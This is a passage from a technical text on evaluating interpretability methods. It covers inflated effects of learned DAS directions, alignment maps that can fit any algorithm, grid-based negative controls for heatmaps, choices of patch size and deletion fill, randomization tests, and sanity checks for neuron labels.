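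The standard DAS loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more probable, even after the patch has had as much effect as switching the entire input. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single DAS directions in 14 language models, from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first tested directions in the last vector before the output, where patching the whole vector has exactly the same effect as switching the input. In 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, patching the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole vector. The median for each model ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the whole vector's effect.

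To check whether the loss was responsible, they retrained the same initial directions to match the effect of switching the input instead of maximising the new answer's probability. The typical direction's effect was then within 3% of the effect of switching the input.

Inside the network, the right target for a direction's effect is the effect of patching the whole vector at the same position and layer, which is usually smaller than the effect of switching the input. In six small models, directions trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than the whole vector at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. Directions trained to match the effect of switching the input also exceeded the whole vector's effect at most depths. Directions trained to match the whole vector's effect came close to it.

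In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film from a short review that included the words "I cherished it". Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced the whole layer 10 vector at "cherished" with its value from the opposite review. This changed the model's judgement by 9% of the full effect of switching reviews, while patching only the learned direction changed it by 86%. When they held the attention weights at their original values, the learned direction's effect fell to about 9%. The direction had apparently worked mainly by making later heads attend more to "cherished", which the real change of input did not do.

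There were also 4,300 places where intervening on a learned direction changed the output but patching the whole vector had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of the learned directions' effects at these places were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of switching the input. A heatmap of learned effects would still mark these places as carrying the variable.

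The same problem affects published rankings. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in language models, the median DAS score is two to three times the score for patching the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that a higher score doesn't by itself show that DAS found a better location. At least one published excess may be noise, though. One study reported a score of 109.8% for a sentiment direction, where patching the whole layer gives exactly 100%. A repeat gave 114.7%, but with an interval from 85% to 137%, which includes 100%.

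If intervening on a direction has a larger effect than intervening on the whole activation, that doesn't prove the direction is wrong. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream. They had other evidence for it, including its similarity to the direction that the name-copying heads respond to most.

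The comparison also depends on which set of units counts as the whole. In the toy network, intervening on the $h_1 + h_2$ direction changes the output by −2. Swapping all three hidden units has the same effect, so a researcher who made only that comparison would see nothing unusual. The effect looks excessive only when compared with swapping just $h_1$ and $h_2$, which leaves the output unchanged.

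### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS is limited to rotations, but the general definition of causal abstraction allows any *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into a new set of variables. Researchers swap some of these variables between runs, then use the inverse function to turn the result back into activations.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map is unrestricted and certain conditions hold, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for it, so the standard doesn't rule out any of those algorithms. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, that every answer is reachable from some activations in each layer, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models come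 close to meeting these conditions.

Roughly, the result holds because a complicated enough map can work as a lookup table that carries out the algorithm itself, so the network only has to output the answer. The map can use the activations to identify which inputs the swapped values came from, then produce new activations that make the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires.

Sutter and colleagues learned maps like this for a small three-layer network trained on the task with two pairs. With rotations, the match with the two-pair algorithm was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which suggests that the two separate results are available only in the earlier layers. With a flexible nonlinear map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence about where the two results are available. A flexible map even reached over 80% accuracy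 on an untrained network with random weights.

They found the same with indirect object identification in Pythia, a family of language models. The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then chooses one. Nonlinear maps matched it perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, and also matched it to the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. The model with 410 million parameters could do the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map matched the algorithm to this model nearly perfectly at every stage, including before training, while the rotation's accuracy roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

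For the task with two pairs, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first input and computes the answer from the copy, but no map did better than about 50%. They attribute this to the limited size of their nonlinear maps. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that training will find it.

The obvious restriction is to allow only rotations or other linear maps, which are too simple to store a table of answers for every combination of inputs. Sutter and colleagues recommend this if there is reason to believe that the network stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers have criticised linear maps both for allowing too much and for allowing too little. Some small networks trained on artificial tasks store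 variables nonlinearly, but at the time there was no known example in a pretrained large language model, so allowing only linear maps may miss few of the variables that language models actually store.

Another useful restriction is to test the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their nonlinear maps failed, as a lookup table would.

Neither restriction prevents the inflated effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz found, because those come from a single direction, the simplest linear unit. Testing on new inputs doesn't remove them either, since a direction can push the output too far in the same way for every name. On unfamiliar sentence templates for indirect object identification with two names, learned directions still had a larger effect than switching the whole input in all 13 models where Tanyel and Ayvaz could check. Ruling out both problems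 requires a simple map, chosen in advance and tested on new inputs, and evidence that the network produces the effect at that site when the whole state changes.

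## Tests that expose a false location

Patching the whole state is a good control for claims about a network's internal units, but claims about pixels need other tests. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog", the heatmap is brightest over one ear, and someone concludes that the model used the ear to identify the dog. That conclusion is true only if the ear's pixels raised the score for "dog" and raised it more than other parts of the picture, and no single test checks both conditions.

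### Regions that cannot matter

A *negative control* is a unit that cannot have affected the output. Any credit it receives is an error, so we can detect a wrong explanation without knowing the right one. The bottom strip of the masked VGG16 was a negative control. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) built negative controls from ordinary photographs.

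They started from an existing test, the *Grid Pointing Game* (GridPG), which joins four photographs of different classes into a 2-by-2 grid and explains one class at a time. If $A^+(p)$ is the positive attribution at pixel $p$, the score for the dog's quarter of the grid is

$$L_{\text{dog}} = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{dog's quarter}} A^+(p)}{\sum_{\text{all } p} A^+(p)}$$

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one scores 0.25. Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the model classified with at least 99% confidence, so that each quarter would contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others.

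A quarter of the grid sometimes contains evidence for another quarter's class. One grid had dogs of two breeds in opposite corners, and features of one dog influenced the score for the other. A map for one dog's class could then be correct to highlight the other dog's ear. Because the network processes the whole grid together, GridPG can't distinguish an inaccurate map from an accurate map of a model that uses the wrong quarter.

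*DiFull* removes this ambiguity by changing the network so that each photograph goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier. The score for the top-left dog can then depend only on the top-left photograph. Rao and colleagues also put a photograph of the same class in the bottom-right corner. A method that marks all dog-like features will highlight both dogs, although only one can affect the score. *DiPart* is a milder version in which the whole grid goes through the convolutional layers together, but each classifier uses only the cells centred over its own photograph. Another photograph can affect that classifier's score only where receptive fields cross the border.

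Rao and colleagues made 2,000 maps per method for each test, using VGG11 and ResNet-18. On GridPG, gradient methods applied to pixels put positive scores outside the correct quarter nearly as often as inside it. They were almost perfect on DiFull because its design disconnects the pixels outside that quarter, which makes their gradients zero. Grad-CAM did well on GridPG but worse on DiFull, because averaging the gradients over the grid kept it from distinguishing the two dogs. A method that gives both dogs equal credit can't score above 0.5.

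*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) gives GridPG scores for methods that hide parts of the image. KernelSHAP, which hides random combinations of regions and fits an additive model to the results, scored 0.85. Hiding one patch at a time scored 0.66, and RISE only 0.28. But RISE gives nearly every pixel some positive score, and GridPG counts all of these scores. The same thing happened on photographs of industrial defects. RISE ranked defect pixels well above their surroundings (an AUROC of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance), yet only 2.1% of its positive attribution fell inside the box around the defect, compared with 1.9% for a random map. A map that ranks the pixels well can therefore get a low GridPG score.

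Another reason Grad-CAM does well on GridPG is that its task is easier. At the last convolutional layer, it has to explain only the classifier on top, while a method that scores pixels has to explain the entire network. Rao and colleagues therefore applied every method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer, treating everything below the chosen layer as fixed preprocessing. At the last layer, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input located the right quarter about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did very poorly at early layers. Much of the apparent difference between methods came from the choice of layer, so a fair comparison has to use the same layer for every method. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found the same trends in deeper networks, including ResNet-152.

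For the claim about the ear, DiFull can show that a method tends to highlight dogs' ears in photographs that had no effect on the output. It can't show whether the ear or the muzzle mattered within the photograph that did affect the output, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge.

### Changing the unit

If the ear is the most important part, it should still rank first when the method divides the image into different units. Suppose the dog wears a collar, and a row of eight pixels crosses both the ear and the collar. The pixels contribute 0, 0, 3, 1, −2, 2, 2 and 1 to the score for "dog", and the contributions add up. The ear covers pixels 3 and 4, and the collar covers pixels 6 to 8. The method hides one patch at a time and records how far the score falls.

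| Patches | Fall in the score for each patch | Most important patch |
|---|---|---|
| Two pixels wide, starting at pixel 1 | 0, 4, 0, 3 | Ear |
| Four pixels wide, starting at pixel 1 | 4, 3 | The half with the ear |
| Two pixels wide, starting at pixel 2 | 3, −1, 4 | Collar |
| Ear, gap and collar as separate patches | 4, −2, 5 | Collar |

The collar contributed more than the ear, but the first row supports the ear, and so does doubling the patch size. Moving the patches by one pixel gives the correct answer. The original patches had split the collar and combined one of its pixels with the pixel that lowered the score. Joining the two-pixel patches to make the four-pixel ones kept the same split, so the agreement between the two sizes added little evidence.

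To test a heatmap drawn from a feature map, one can shift the photograph by half a cell (16 pixels in ResNet-50), recompute the heatmap and shift it back. If the brightest point has moved from the ear to the neck, the heatmap can't locate the evidence more precisely than the distance between them.

Patch size matters most in large images. A 16 by 16 grid divides a 224-pixel-wide photograph into patches 14 pixels wide, but an 8,192-pixel-wide one into patches 512 pixels wide. Danese and colleagues made artificial scenes in which a model had to detect a checkerboard square between 16 and 256 pixels wide. At 8,192 pixels, earlier methods whose patches grow with the image put their highest score inside the square at most 7% of the time. Danese and colleagues' method starts with large patches and repeatedly splits those that affect the output, down to 8 pixels wide. It found the square at least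 99.5% of the time at every image size. Without the splitting, its average success rate fell from 99.7% to 66.5%.

Finer units don't always help. Jia and colleagues ran RISE on photographs of damaged products with masks of 8 by 8, 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 cells. For their vision transformer, the average probability during deletion, where lower is better, was 0.66, 0.99 and 0.91 respectively. The comparison is rough because the first figure comes from 200 images and the others from 50. The finer masks may have scored worse because random masks give a noisier estimate for each cell when there are more cells.

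Aggregating pixel scores differently can make two attribution methods agree more closely. Rao and colleagues blurred the pixel scores from Integrated Gradients while keeping their signs, so nearby positive and negative scores cancelled. On VGG11, the most blurred version scored higher than Grad-CAM on GridPG. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores across images rose from 0.34 to 0.80, so they tended to succeed and fail on the same images. Much of their earlier disagreement evidently came from a difference in level of detail. Blurring gradient times input on ResNet-18 brought no such improvement.

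If the claim is about a learned "ear" feature, the equivalent test is to repeat the analysis with a larger dictionary, which might have separate features for floppy and pointed ears. The claim passes if ablating all the active ear features has about the same effect as ablating the original one.

If the location an explanation reports changes with the unit, the evidence does not support a location that precise. The location could be wrong even if it does not change, since seven CAM methods all highlighted the strip of the image that the masked VGG16 could not see.

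### Covering the ear

The most direct test is to cover the ear and run the model again. Covering the area around the ear, first alone and then together with the ear, also helps. The table shows what four possible results, measured by the fall in the logit for "dog", would imply about the claim.

| Ear covered | Surroundings covered | Both covered | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | The evidence is in the ear |
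| 0 | 4 | 4 | The evidence is next to the ear |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | Either one is enough |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | The model needs both |

Covering only the ear would make the second row look the same as the third, and the first the same as the fourth. Danese and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their search, which can discard a region if the same evidence also appears elsewhere. The dog's other ear is one such place, so the test should also cover both ears.

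The result of a test also depends on how specific the model's output classes are. Many image classifiers have a separate class for each breed of dog, so covering a dog's ear may only make the model switch from "husky" to "malamute". The ear then helped the model identify the breed, but the model could still recognise a dog without it. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) criticises most tests of heatmaps for ignoring how specific a question is, such as whether it asks about the breed or only whether the image shows a dog.

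What replaces the ear also matters. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) tested LIME, which hides superpixels, with eight simple fills, including black and several average colours. In a photograph of a band-aid, LIME did not identify the band-aid as the most important region with any of the eight. Such fills can fail to hide a region when the new colour is close to the old one, or when the region's outline reveals what was there. A brown ear filled with its average colour is still brown and ear-shaped. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that filling each region with its own average colour hid less information than using one colour everywhere, especially when the image was divided into many small regions.

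A well-chosen region can seem unimportant when it is covered if its border closely follows the object's outline. In *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023), covering the superpixels that seemed most important in ImageNet photographs affected the model less than covering random regions. This is probably because the superpixels followed the object's outline and left its shape visible, while the random regions had smoother borders that distorted the shape.

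Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how well the shape of a mask predicts an image's class. They trained a classifier on masks that showed which pixels an attribution method had ranked highest, but not the pixels' colours. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, it was right almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full pictures.

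Rong and colleagues make the fill blend in by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours (1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones) and adding a little noise. Neighbouring pixels may also be missing, so the method solves for all the missing pixels at once. They ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed colour and 0.61 with the blended fill. These figures are for classifiers retrained on the altered pictures, but they were nearly the same without retraining.

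Even a blended fill puts something where the ear was, and the network may respond to it. DiFull avoids this by cutting the connections from the irrelevant photographs instead of covering their pixels.

### Deletion scores have units too

A deletion score is the model's average confidence as pixels are removed in the order of a map's scores, so it depends on how many pixels are removed at each step. In a 224-pixel-square photograph, a step of 5% removes about 2,500 pixels. If the ear covers 900 pixels and falls entirely within the first step, the score is the same whether the map ranked the ear first or last among those 2,500 pixels. The evidence may cover less than 0.01% of a very large image, so Danese and colleagues start with tiny steps and make them larger as deletion proceeds.

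The choice of what replaces deleted pixels can change which method scores best. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) compared three methods on handwritten digits, changing only the replacement. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Random noise | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 25.2 | 19.3 |
| Plain gradients | 20.2 | 23.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.9 | 24.9 |

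Changing the fill moved relevance propagation from last to first. Both fills are common, so a researcher could choose the one that favours the method they prefer. Rollout likewise fell from first to third of four combinations of method and model when Jia and colleagues switched from black to blurred pixels on their wafer images. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the methods under every reasonable setting and averaging the ranks. This makes manipulation harder but takes much more computing time, and someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable.

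*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* examined these problems in breast MRI. Its model, a vision transformer that processes each scan slice by slice, classified scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The dataset had 1,022 scans, and the model classified 57% of the 116 test scans correctly. The study compared four ways of removing patches, in steps of 5%. Two filled the patches with black or white values more extreme than any in the test scans, and one used the lowest intensity in the scan itself. The fourth, *attention masking*, stopped the transformer from attending to the removed patches. The table shows the average confidence for some of the methods, where lower is better.

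| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, every method scored about the same as random removal. A model that gave the same answer for every scan would average 0.33 over the three classes, so the black patches had probably disrupted the model almost completely wherever they were placed. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beat random removal by 0.176.

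The study concludes that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how one removes patches. The evidence is weak at the top of the table, where Grad-CAM and weighted rollout swap ranks but differ by at most 0.01, with overlapping confidence intervals. The stronger result is that an unsuitable fill can make a useful map look no better than a random one.

The comparison also depended on whether the maps were specific to one class. When the study averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients, Grad-CAM's score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475. Ordinary rollout, which does not use the class, scored 0.413. Grad-CAM's lead over rollout therefore seems to have come largely from being specific to one class, although a better way of combining the classes might have preserved more of that lead.

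### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues introduced *randomization tests* for heatmaps in 2018. One version replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and recomputes the heatmap. Another trains a copy of the network on shuffled labels. If the dog's ear is just as bright in the new heatmap, the highlight doesn't depend on what the network learned about dogs. The method may only be tracing edges in the photograph.

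Passing the test is much weaker evidence. In the earlier network with two cells, the activations are (4, 4) and the class weights are (1, 0). Grad-CAM gives (2, 2), although the second cell contributes nothing. If the weights are replaced with the random values −1 and 0.5, their average is −0.25, so both cells get −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The map has changed completely, as the test requires, but the original map was still wrong about the second cell. The test checks only whether a map depends on the weights, so Grad-CAM can pass it and still give locations the wrong credit, even highlighting regions that can't affect the network's output.

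A map can also depend on the network but hardly at all on the picture. Jia and colleagues found that Grad-CAM on a version of ResNet-18 placed nearly the same blob in the upper left corner of all nine wafers they displayed, one per class. On DenseNet-121, the blob was usually in one of the lower corners. The rank correlation between the heatmaps and the defective pixels was only 0.04 and 0.02 for these two networks, compared with 0.32 for rollout on the transformer. Because the blob's position differed between networks, random weights might well have moved it, and a randomization test would then have missed the problem. A simple check is to flip the dog photograph from left to right and see whether the bright spot moves with the ear.

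Wickstrøm and colleagues cite earlier findings that the results of randomization tests depend on how researchers rescale the maps, the order in which they randomize the layers, and how they measure similarity.

### Checking the label on a neuron

Someone might instead claim that the model used a "dog's ear" neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues adapted sanity checks to test the measures researchers use to score such labels. They take a correct label, make it wrong and see whether its score falls. The *missing labels test* removes the label from a random half of the inputs it applies to. The *extra labels test* adds it to other inputs at random until it covers twice as many inputs as before.

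Suppose four of 20 photographs show a dog's ear, and a neuron is active on only those four. Two of the dog ears are floppy, and four other photographs show the ears of cats or people.

| Label | Active photographs that fit the label | Fitting photographs that activate the neuron | Overlap divided by union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's ear | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Floppy dog's ear | 50% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Ear | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

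If a neuron responds to dogs' ears, *recall* doesn't distinguish the correct label, "dog's ear", from the broader "ear". Researchers use recall when they show people the photographs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the label fits. *Precision* doesn't distinguish "dog's ear" from the narrower "floppy dog's ear". The overlap between the label and the neuron's activations, divided by their union, distinguishes the correct label from both wrong ones.

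Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures on image and language models. A measure passed if it gave the altered label a lower score more than 90% of the time in both tests. Five measures clearly passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, overlap divided by union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall never fell in the extra labels test on real neurons, and precision fell only 46% of the time in the missing labels test.

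The results also depend on how researchers choose the inputs. Correlation detected extra labels more than 99% of the time on an ordinary sample, but only 60% when half of the sample came from the inputs that activated the neuron most. Many of the failures involved rare concepts. If only a few inputs show a dog's ear, a measure such as accuracy depends mostly on inputs where the neuron is inactive and the label doesn't apply.

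Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient. The tests also cover only what activates a neuron, so the claim that the model used that neuron to answer "dog" still requires an ablation.

### Choosing a test

The table lists common mismatches between the unit of computation and the unit of explanation, with a warning sign and a quick test for each.

| Mismatch | Symptom | Cheapest test |
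|---|---|---|
| One weight for a whole channel | A second, irrelevant dog lights up | Recompute the map with a separate gradient for each cell |
| Coarse cells stretched over pixels | A smooth blob covers the ear and much else | Shift the photograph by half a cell |
| Scores with opposite signs added up | The sum and the norm rank words differently | Compare the sum with the sum of absolute values |
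| A position treated as its token | Empty sky or a start marker is brightest | Change the patch or word at the input |
| Attention treated as contribution | A token with a tiny value vector gets a high score | Multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector |
| One feature credited for a group's effect | Ablating the feature changes little | Ablate the related features together |
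| A head's scores pooled over positions | A head seems useless but matters on some prompts | Score each position separately |
| A patch wider than the layer it names | The peak disappears when the patch covers one layer | Patch each layer alone |
| A patch narrower than the state it names | The part has a larger effect than the whole | Patch the whole state |
| A label based on the strongest examples | Other inputs that fit the label don't activate the neuron | Compute the correlation on a random sample |

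Anyone who reports that a model recognised a dog by its ear should also state:

- which unit the method measured, such as a cell in a 7-by-7 grid or a feature from a dictionary of a given size, and at which layer
- how the method combined the scores, and whether it kept their signs
- how it carried the scores over to pixels or words
- which output it explained, such as the logit for one breed or the total probability of all breeds
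- what happened when the researchers covered the ear alone and together with its surroundings, and what fill they used
- how a random map scored on the same test
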